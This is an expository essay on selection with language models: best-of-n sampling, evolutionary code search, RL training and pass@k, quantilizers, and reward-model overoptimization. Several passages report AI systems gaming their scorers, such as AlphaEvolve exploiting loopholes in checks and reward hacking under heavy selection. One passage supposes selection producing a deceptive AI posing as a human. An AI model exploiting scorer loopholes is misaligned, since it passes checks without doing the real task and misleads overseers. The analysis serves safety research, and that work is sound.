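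Two differences could explain why feedback looks better here than in the token comparison. First, both sides got 64 proposals, but their token use wasn't matched. If changing a program takes six times as many tokens as writing one from scratch, prompting should have had about 300 draws, though the ratio may be smaller for these short controllers. The flat curve suggests that 300 draws would not have closed the gap, but nobody ran them. Second, the budget was tiny compared with the thousands of samples in the other study, where sampling had time to catch up.

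The tasks also differ in how much the model can learn from feedback. The prompt for the controller task left out the curve that relates signal quality to speed. Without feedback, the model has to guess this curve, however many samples it generates, but the results of earlier controllers provide evidence about it. The rules for packing circles fit in the task description, so the model has less to learn from feedback. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it.

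### How the scorer and the problem set the limits

The person who writes the scorer also decides what counts as a solution, and this can matter more than the search. One of the nine problems in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* is to minimise a quantity connected with an uncertainty principle. The best value had been 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study lowered it to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem themselves, outside the search loop, so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. All three methods now reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

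Hints in the prompt have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. It found the best known packing in all three runs with that advice, and in one of three runs with a bare description of the task. Someone who sees only the final packing could easily credit the evolutionary loop with knowledge that came from the prompt.

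### When feedback adds something that more samples would not

The example of a packing rule that differs from BestFit by several changes can show how these results fit together if it includes the compute that feedback uses. Suppose that a fresh sample has a 10% chance of containing each change, independently of the others, that each change lowers the box count by itself, and that revising a program takes six times as much compute as drawing a fresh sample. With feedback, the first change comes from fresh samples and each later one from revising the best program so far. The table gives the expected compute, measured in fresh samples.

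| Changes needed | Independent sampling | Feedback, 10% chance per revision | Feedback, 1% chance per revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 | 610 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 130 | 1,210 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 190 | 1,810 |

With two changes, feedback saves barely enough tokens to offset its longer prompts, roughly as in most of the token comparisons. With four, it uses less than a fiftieth of the tokens needed without feedback. The last column assumes that the model's bias towards familiar forms makes it ten times less likely to propose a useful change to a program it has just seen. Feedback then uses more tokens at two and three changes and saves tokens only at four.

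Feedback helps more than extra samples when a solution needs several successive improvements that each raise the score, and the model keeps proposing new ones after seeing the earlier winners. It can also help when a solution needs only a few steps, if the scores reveal facts missing from the task description. The advantage disappears if the changes raise the score only in combination. Extra samples work better when good answers are fairly common, or when the model answers every request for a change with the same few programs.

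An engineer can estimate most of this with little compute before choosing a method. The logs show how much compute a revision takes compared with a fresh sample. To estimate the chance of a useful change, the engineer can ask the model for a few hundred revisions of one good program and count how many score higher.

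## Does training on the winners extend what the generator can express?

Evolutionary loops like AlphaEvolve's leave the model's weights unchanged. If the reweighting objection is right, retraining the model on the winners instead would make good answers more frequent but would not let the model solve anything it could not solve before. Researchers have tested this prediction repeatedly since 2025.

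### How selection gets into the weights

The simplest method is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*:

1. Sample many answers from the model.
2. Score them and keep the ones that pass.
3. Train the model to make the kept answers more probable, in the same way that it first learned from human text.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers to a problem is correct, and training on only the correct ones makes the model reproduce their distribution perfectly. Each correct answer is then 1,000 times as likely as before, and the wrong answers disappear. Wu and colleagues prove that ideal reweighting by a pass/fail score multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. So if 1% of the correct answers used a strange method before training, 1% of them still do.

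A graded score, such as a box count, does separate the best answers from the merely good. *Variational best-of-n* trains a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have returned. Engineers can then apply best-of-n to the trained model and train again. If each draw is already as good as the best of ten, the best of ten such draws is as good as the best of 100. After R perfect rounds, one draw is as good as the best of nᴿ original draws. With n = 10, a top-scoring packing rule that originally appeared once in 1,000 draws would appear in 1% of draws after one round, 10% after two and 63% after three. This cumulative selection reaches the full factor of nᴿ, which is the upper limit for feedback through a prompt.

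Real training falls short of this because it uses a finite number of winners. In the first round, only about one in every 100 batches of ten contains the rare rule. If the engineers train on 50 batches, they will probably miss it, and the model will learn to win without it.

### No winner, no signal

Most reasoning models learn through a related method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In GRPO, a common version, the model answers each problem several times. Training raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the rest.

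The size of each push is the answer's score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it gets a push of +3.9, and each of the 15 wrong answers gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so every push is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a problem contributes nothing to the update, so the model learns least from the problems that most need a new idea.

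In groups of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 57% on a problem that the model solves one time in ten and 0.8% on a problem that it solves one time in 1,000. Selection can therefore start only on problems that the generator already solves occasionally.

### Trained models against their base models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the same models before that training, called *base models*. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters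 scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training and tested it on olympiad-level problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model nearly tripled its success rate on a first attempt but gradually lost the ability to solve some problems that it could once have solved with repeated attempts. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, however, models trained with each of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly higher than the base model even at 256 samples.

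Averages like these could hide newly solved problems if the trained model also failed on problems the base model had solved, so it helps to look at individual problems. On a 2024 competition set of 30 problems, Yue and colleagues report that the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a stretch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

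Wu and colleagues did this on a larger scale, with up to 16,384 samples per problem. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained model still solved 93 to 99% of the problems that its base model had solved. At most 2% of the trained model's successes were on problems that the base model had not solved. One of the models came from ProRL, a method that uses unusually long reinforcement learning. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that long training can let a model solve problems that extensive sampling from the base model cannot. Wu and colleagues found some support for this. The second version of the ProRL model gained 48 problems, 39 of them outside mathematics, but lost 175. The first version stayed ahead of its base model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest budget tested.

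Tool use over many steps might be a better place to look for new abilities, since text written by people contains few examples of it. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) tested 14 pairs of models on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, giving the base models a simple prompt and a forgiving way to call tools. The largest Gemma 4 base model solved over 85% of the shopping tasks within 128 tries, and its trained version solved 56%. Training moved many tasks from sometimes solved to always or never solved. The share that the model always solved rose from 0% to 26%, and the share that it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44%. The exact training recipes for these models are not public and probably include more than reinforcement learning.

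A study of a model's internal activity supports the same account. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) broke a small model's activity into interpretable features and found that training mostly strengthened about ten of them. Many were related to formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around mathematical expressions. Directly strengthening those features in the base model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%, when answers had to appear in a particular format. Accuracy without regard to format changed much less.

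In a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 school-level mathematics problems that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. But these problems were not hard for the base model, which solved them on 23.5% of single samples. The result shows where ordinary gains come from but has little bearing on problems at the edge of a model's ability. Du and colleagues also trained the model for another 2,000 steps, which raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. They regard this as a modest gain in real reasoning.

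### Why the range shrinks

If the reweighting objection is right, a trained model will solve the same problems as its base model, not fewer. Wu and colleagues prove that ideal reweighting can't lower pass@k at any k, because it can only make correct answers more likely. The observed losses must come from differences between actual and ideal training.

One difference is that all problems share the same weights. A training update that helps on one problem changes the model's answers to others, including problems whose rare correct answers did not appear in any group, so training did nothing to preserve them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses are concentrated on these problems. In its experiments, the model kept the rare correct answers when it was held close to its original behaviour on those problems and trained normally on the rest.

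Yue and colleagues suggest that gains are so few because text has too many possibilities to explore effectively. A Go program can improve without a fixed ceiling by trying moves, because there are few enough legal moves to explore. In text, a sample that differs greatly from what the base model usually writes is almost always nonsense, so it scores zero, and training then makes such samples even rarer.

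Training on solutions from outside the model doesn't have this problem. Yue and colleagues found that a version of a base model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, clearly outperformed the base model at every k. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems, once by reinforcement learning and once on supplied solutions. Coverage at 256 samples fell on four of six benchmarks after reinforcement learning and on none after training on the solutions. Selecting from a model's own outputs thus has a different effect from training on outside solutions, even when the problems are the same.

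### Problems that started at zero

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that training can teach a model to solve new problems without outside solutions. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for the machines and new families of puzzles, so the model's training data could not have contained the answers. One family, called HAS, requires a machine that accepts a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

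The base model, with four billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary training with a pass/fail reward also failed, because no program ever passed. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages. The first stage rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. The second stage rewarded only programs that passed all the tests. For about 450 steps almost nothing seemed to happen, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%. The trained model solved every test puzzle.

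The number of programs sampled in the second stage helps explain the delay. Each step sampled 768 programs, so 450 steps sampled about 345,000. At a success rate of one in 10,000, about 35 of those would have been winners, enough for selection to work on. The first stage gave the same kind of partial credit that let the corn breeders make progress through small gains.

The recipe has limits. On a harder puzzle family, programs passed more of the test cases at first, but none ever passed them all. Replacing the first stage with training on easier puzzles worked when those puzzles also involved matching patterns, but not when they involved comparing numbers. In separate experiments, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It then solved 60 to 70% of cases that combined separately learned skills, such as handling a moving box and gravity together, but almost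 none that required a different kind of insight, such as finding a starting position that makes the motion repeat forever.

The curriculum of Cai and colleagues makes up for the missing signal with solutions from a teacher model. Each of its three rounds begins by drawing 256 samples per problem to find out which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never. The teacher then writes solutions for only 20 problems, ten that the model rarely solves and ten that it narrowly fails to solve. The model trains briefly on these solutions and then with ordinary reinforcement learning.

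Averaged over five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The pass@k curves often rose at both small and large k, a pattern that Yue and colleagues had not found. The base models had failed on 538 problems within 256 samples, counting each model's failures separately, and the curriculum made 226 of those solvable. After training, 350 problems were unsolved, so the models also lost 38 that they had solved before. For one model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning did better than the curriculum at 256 samples on two of three benchmarks, and on one it tripled the base model's score. So even without a teacher, the effect of training varies a great deal with the starting model.

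The curriculum is weaker evidence against the reweighting objection than the puzzles are, because the teacher supplied solutions. The Illinois breeders never brought in outside corn, whereas this method does bring in a little outside material.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, explains the conflicting results by distinguishing a model's ability to produce whole solutions from its ability to carry out the individual steps. If the model already produces some whole solutions, training makes them common. If it can't do the steps, it needs more data first. A third kind of model can do every step but never puts them together. In tests on three small models, reinforcement learning failed in this case if no complete solution turned up during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps made complete solutions appear occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced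 large gains.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

Most of this evidence depends on pass@k, which can't show that a model could never produce a solution. If 128 independent samples all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues calculate that even after 8,192 failures, the rate could be as high as about one in 2,700. Across the 100 Manufactoria puzzles, 12,800 failures put the average rate below about one in 4,300, so the base model could still have solved some of them on rare occasions. The experiment therefore refutes the reweighting objection only if "could already produce" means "would produce within a realistic budget".

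Large budgets create the opposite problem, because they give lucky guesses more chances. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time, and within 8,192 tries almost always. Models do not guess uniformly, but a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning still counts as a success.

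Yue and colleagues checked whether the rarest successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved in the easier set, and for five of six in the AIME set, after they left out one ambiguous case. The trained model's figures were 23 of 25 and four of six, so guessing doesn't seem to explain the base model's lead. Luck is also less likely to produce a success in programming, where a program must pass a set of tests, and in the tasks Oh and colleagues chose, which check intermediate actions. Base models caught up in those settings too.

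A bigger limitation for the question of strange solutions is that pass@k measures how many problems a model solves, regardless of method. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that gains at large k don't prove that a model has found strategies outside its base distribution. A model could also solve the same problems as before in an entirely new way without changing its pass@k.

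In their one test that bears on methods, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, and found them about as predictable as the base model's most typical answers. By that measure, selection had made the model more conventional. But the test covered only two problems, and the measure averages over all the tokens in an answer, so one unusual idea in an otherwise ordinary solution would barely change it. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single step that the base model would take once in a million times raises the measure by only about 1.4%.

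### Training on a single problem

In the studies above, training ended before testing began. In *test-time training*, the model trains on the very problem it is trying to solve. It proposes solutions, the scorer ranks them, training updates the weights to favor the better ones, and the model proposes again, so the generator changes during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes such a system, TTT-Discover, and cites MiGrATe as a similar method from about the same time.

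With the same model and the same amount of compute, TTT-Discover achieved significantly better results than ThetaEvolve, the system that beat a human record on the convolution problem with a small open model. ThetaEvolve also trains its model during the search, so the comparison is between two ways of training the generator and doesn't test whether training beats leaving it fixed. The TTT-Discover paper attributes the improvement to its training objective and its rule for choosing which earlier solutions to build on, which belongs to the same family as the rule AlphaGo used to decide which moves to explore.

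The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed matters much less here. A model that answers every request with variations on one packing rule is a poor assistant, but the search has succeeded if that rule is the best anyone has found. Narrowing too early can still trap the search near a mediocre solution. The search also needs partial credit, which a box count or the height of a convolution's peak provides from the first batch.

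## Is the selected output as safe as the generator?

If selection only changes the odds of outputs the generator could already produce, it should not turn a harmless generator into a dangerous one. The n · P(A) bound makes this safety version of the reweighting objection precise. Suppose a model writes something seriously harmful once in a billion draws. Best-of-1,000 then returns a harmful output at most once in a million answers, even if the scorer ranks harmful outputs above everything else. If each harmful output does $10 million of damage, the average damage per answer is one cent without selection and at most $10 with it.

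An engineer could rely on this limit without knowing what the scorer rewards.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, designed the *quantilizer* around this kind of limit. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor wanted an alternative to systems that always take the action with the highest expected score, because such an action may have bad effects that the score leaves out.

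1. Start with a distribution P over actions that one trusts, such as the actions people would take.
2. Rank the actions by score.
3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of P's probability.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under P.

Each action that survives step 3 becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution P, and the others become impossible. If an action x does harm h(x), which is never negative, the expected harm is the sum of h(x) · P(x)/q over the surviving actions, which is at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing from P. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of drawing from P, and one that draws from the top 1% does at most 100 times.

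MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making another deadly disease more common. People would almost never propose this, so it is very rare in a distribution of human plans and stays rare after quantilizing, even if it scores well.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm. A strategy that raised some action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q would break the limit if all the harm came from that action.

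Best-of-n has the same limit, with n in place of 1/q, but its output scores slightly lower on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 averages 3.37. Best-of-n scores lower because it sometimes draws a poor batch, in which even the best output is mediocre.

### What the guarantee assumes

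A commenter on the online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the guarantee needs an upper bound on how much each action's score overstates its real value. The post's writer doubts that useful bounds exist. The cap on the probability of harm holds however severe the harm is, but a cap on expected harm is useful only if the expected harm was small before selection. If the one-in-a-billion output could do $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10,000 per draw before selection and up to $10 million after it.

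Harms also have to be counted without subtracting benefits. Suppose one output in 1,000 loses $1 million and another one in 1,000 gains $1 million, so the generator breaks even on average. If the scorer ranks the losing outputs highest, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 loses $1 million every time.

A rate of harmful outputs as low as one in a billion is hard to verify. To be 95% confident of it by sampling, an engineer would need to see about three billion harmless outputs in a row. After a million harmless outputs, the true rate could still be three in a million. The upper limit on the chance that best-of-1,000 selects a harmful output would then be 0.3%.

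A more serious difficulty is that P has to be the distribution the system actually samples from. Taylor's example is a distribution over human actions, but an engineer has only a model of those actions, and the model's rare outputs may be things that people never do.

Imitation training does little to stop selection from returning text that no person would write. It heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to text that people wrote, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to text that nobody would write. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly, except that one output in a million is something no person would produce. The KL divergence of the model from its human sources, which training tries to reduce, is then about one millionth of a nat, too small to detect in any training run. But if the scorer ranks the inhuman output highest, best-of-1,000,000 will probably return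 it. Cutting off the least likely tokens removes some of these outputs, but not those made of ordinary tokens in an unusual order.

The guarantee also weakens when selection is repeated. Under the nᴿ rule, three rounds of best-of-1,000 with feedback can make a harm up to a billion times as likely, so the guarantee no longer usefully limits a harm that started at one in a billion. Selecting an output one part at a time compounds in the same way. With 20 options at each of 50 choices, a particular program can become up to 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a strategy consists of many moves.

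Even without feedback, the risks of separate decisions add up. A system that makes 1,000 selected decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, has about a 31% chance of causing serious harm at least once in a year.

### Do power and danger rise together?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building a quantilizer by prompting a language model to write as a good person with a certain task, sampling many plans, and returning the best. With one sample, the result is about as safe and as capable as a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry. Taking more samples produces better plans by selecting ones that are less likely under the trusted distribution, and this weakens the safety guarantee.

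In the post's example, the model writes as a biologist. With more selection, it may write as the same biologist having the best insight of a lifetime, as a more capable biologist than any now alive, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist. The writer adds that the gain is small for the resources it takes, and that a larger model with longer training might improve the answers more efficiently.

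One reply is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, in cases where the trusted distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. They were never meant to make generative models themselves safer. The replies also suggest that the trade-off between filtering and safety matters less than whether the training data was safe, and that engineers could avoid repeated sampling by training a second model on the filtered outputs. Repeating that training, though, would bring back the compounding.

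Another commenter proposes feeding the model's outputs back into its training data, so that the "pretty good" biology it produces gradually improves without anyone having to ask for an extreme output. The post's writer finds it plausible that this could lead smoothly from an average human to a very dangerous model. The nᴿ rule supports this view, because the effects of small steps multiply.

Still, the post's main argument is about the guaranteed cap on harm, not the actual risk. The cap rises with n whatever the scorer does, but the risk rises only if harmful outputs score well. If they are no more common at the top of the ranking than elsewhere, a one-in-a-billion harm stays at one in a billion for any n, while a good answer found once in 1,000 draws becomes likely as n grows.

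Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, explain more formally why competence is dangerous. They study agents pursuing a fixed objective that is defined only by outcomes and approximates what the designer wants. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world. Unlike the post's writer, they conclude that limiting capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

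This is encouraging for moderate selection, but their safe starting point is a policy with no information about the world. A language model has a lot of this information, so a random sample from it may be far more competent than a robot that falls over. Their result does not establish that such a sample is harmless.

### When the score is only a proxy

How well harmful or worthless outputs score depends on how closely the scorer tracks what people want. Many scorers are reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and sometimes get them wrong. The winner of a large batch is likely to be a candidate that the scorer overrates, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect the winner's curse, as economists do.

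Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The winner of 1,000 draws scores about 4.6 above the mean on average, but its true quality is only about 2.3 above the mean. Selecting on true quality itself would give 3.2. More selection still helps in this model, but the winner's true quality rises more slowly than its score.

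Real scorers can do worse. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the human judges. Smaller models, with between three million and three billion parameters, learned to predict its preferences and then served as the scorers. Gao and colleagues measured how the judge rated the outputs that the smaller models selected. For best-of-n, the true reward followed

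R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, and α and β depend on the scorer. The reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and falls back to the generator's average at d = α/β. KL divergence is d², so selection cancels its whole benefit at four times the divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 3 nats, or best-of-54, the benefit would be gone at about 12 nats, or best-of-450,000.

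Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data raised the peak true reward. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at about the same divergence.

Their work left open how the limit depends on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that under simple assumptions the best achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the scorer learned from and K is the KL divergence that selection may use. Since the divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, this suggests that the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The gain itself grows much more slowly. If every comparison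 is relevant to the question at hand, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical maximum by about 40%.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter judge, smaller scorers and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the training labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest scorer, the formula was hard to distinguish from plain log M. Both studies used a model as the judge, so neither measured what people would have thought of the winning outputs.

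### Errors at the top of the ranking

A scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to best-of-n results, because best-of-n uses only the top of the ranking. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of outputs by score. *Whether or Where?* shows how the result depends on the distribution of the scorer's errors, assuming that the errors are independent of quality and that quality has a ceiling. With normally distributed errors, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the ceiling as n grows. With Laplace errors, where extremes are somewhat more common, it levels off below the ceiling. With heavy-tailed errors, where extremes are far more common, an extremely high score is almost always the result of a large error, and the winner's quality eventually falls back to the average.

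Normally distributed errors are not always safe, though. If they vary more for bad outputs than for good ones, the highest scores go to bad outputs, and best-of-n can do worse than a random draw.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study this last situation for problems with right and wrong answers. Selection succeeds if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at about

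n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

samples. Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If correct answers average one point higher, with standard deviations of 1 for correct and 1.25 for wrong, the crossing comes at about 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, it comes at about 270,000. A small misjudgement of the spread can therefore change the safe number of samples enormously.

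Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a model with a mathematics or programming problem. Correct answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. To decide when to stop sampling early, they propose fitting two normal curves to the scores and treating the one with the higher average as the correct answers. When extra samples were harmful, this method raised accuracy and reduced computation. It would mislead if the scorer rated wrong answers higher on average.

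*Whether or Where?* found failures to be much rarer. It tested 13 reward models on five tasks, and the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on the same programming task. These failures could be severe. One reward model's pick from 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random program.

Those tests had only 32 answers per prompt, compared with 10,000 in the study by Yano and colleagues. A defect that affects only the top 0.01% of scores has almost no effect until the number of answers approaches 10,000, so the two results are compatible. For the same reason, a test with 32 answers can't show that a scorer is safe to use with 1,000.

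Stopping selection exactly at the peak may also be difficult, because true reward could rise again after it falls. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as selection increases, and an algorithm that finds it using examples of true reward. *Whether or Where?* proves the weaker statement that the curve turns no more often than quality does as one moves up the ranking. The weaker statement is the one to rely on, because a scorer whose top 1% is bad but whose top 0.001% is excellent could produce a curve that rises, falls and rises again.

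Heavy tails cause more trouble for training than for best-of-n. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while being no more useful than before, even under a penalty for KL divergence. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

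A small KL divergence does not give the kind of guarantee a quantilizer gives. Suppose training raises one output's probability from one in a trillion to 1% and leaves the model otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, slightly more than that of best-of-two. But training made that output ten billion times as likely, while best-of-two can at most double an output's probability. If the output has a mistaken score of a million, the average score rises by 10,000.

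Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalising the Rényi divergence instead, a family of measures that give more weight to large increases in probability. The most extreme member is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability increases, and a quantilizer limits exactly that factor. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the score from growing without bound, and that the scores of best-of-n winners grow slowly.

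It is unclear how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but warned that future scorers might not be, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

### Sampling text and searching it

All of these limits assume that candidates come from the generator. Suppose a hotel wants a glowing review of 600 tokens, and a program scores how positive a text is. Drawing 1,000 reviews from a language model and keeping the most positive one gives a gushing but readable review. Searching all possible texts of 600 tokens for the highest score is not restricted by the generator's probabilities, so it might give "wonderful" repeated 600 times, or gibberish that the program rates highly.

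Adding a penalty for improbable text doesn't fix the search. If an ordinary 600-token review averages two bits of surprise per token, its exact text has a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁰⁰. A model rarely starts repeating one word, but once it has started, each further repetition is very likely, so the whole repetitive text might have a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The penalty would then favor the repetitive text, which already has the higher score. Sampling rarely produces the repetitive text because there are around 2¹²⁰⁰ ordinary reviews, which together have nearly all the probability.

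Penalizing the divergence of the *whole distribution* instead leads to the target distribution of soft best-of-n, which gives high-scoring texts a probability bonus. A draw from that target is still an ordinary review unless the bonus for the repetition is large enough to offset the 40 bits.

In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the language model writes programs that then search for solutions, so the n · P(A) bound applies to the text of the programs but not to the objects they find. MIRI anticipated a version of this problem, in which a system that aims only for a good enough result might build a second system that maximises without restraint. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would avoid this if the trusted distribution made such delegation bizarre. But for a model that learned from human code, writing a program that runs an optimiser is ordinary.

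Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes came from checking a condition only approximately. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the scorer checks it only at a finite set of points, a program can earn a high score with a function that drops below zero between those points. Other loopholes came from relying on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

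These exploits did no damage, because people examined the results. A program that searched hard and a scorer with a gap were enough to produce them, and the generator didn't have to be malicious or even unusual. Sampling fewer programs would have made the exploits rarer, but a check that also proves the function positive between the points would rule out one of them, however many programs were sampled.

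## In what sense is the combination an optimizer?

In AlphaEvolve, the language model only revised programs when prompted, and the scorer only returned numbers. Yet the combination exploited loopholes in ways that look like deliberate attempts to get a high score. People who call this combination an optimizer and people who object to the label often agree on these facts but disagree about what the word requires.

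### Judging by results

The measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* uses a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, which describes what would probably happen without optimization. It does not depend on how a system works. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a system that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores two bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good.

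How strong an optimizer the combination appears to be depends heavily on the baseline. Measured against the generator's own samples, the best of 1,000 packing rules scores about ten bits of optimization. Three rounds of 1,000 with feedback can score about 30 bits, if the baseline is the same chain of revisions without any selection. Suppose instead that engineers run three perfect rounds of best-of-ten and retrain the model on the winners each time. A typical draw from the final model then matches the best of 1,000 from the original model, so it scores about ten bits against the original. The same draw scores only about one bit against the retrained model, because half of that model's draws are at least as good.

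Yudkowsky describes a similar effect in people's judgments. People use their own abilities as the baseline, so a solution that any adult would see at once seems to take little optimization, even though a chimpanzee might never find it.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that the measure leaves out how hard the outcome was to reach. Pressing a button that brings about the best possible world takes the same effort as pressing one that delivers a taco, but it scores vastly more bits. Similarly, a packer who copies the winning rule out of a manual scores as many bits as the search that discovered it. Another commenter replies that the bits measure how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer, and were never a definition of one. That is a fair defence, but it means we can't tell from the bits whether the optimizer was the search, the packer or whoever wrote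 the manual.

Bits of optimization also measure an outcome's rank, which can be very different from its value. In an example from *How to measure optimisation power*, half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit gets a system into that half, and another 100 bits add at most 0.01 to the value.

### Judging by mechanism

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A system does not qualify just by producing good results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but the optimizer was the person who searched for a good design.

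The warehouse program passes this test because it searches by sampling and ranking rules, and its objective is the code that counts boxes. It passes with 1,000 samples or two, with or without feedback, so passing doesn't show how far the output will move. If a human judge picks the winner, the objective is in the judge's head, and the software passes only in combination with the judge.

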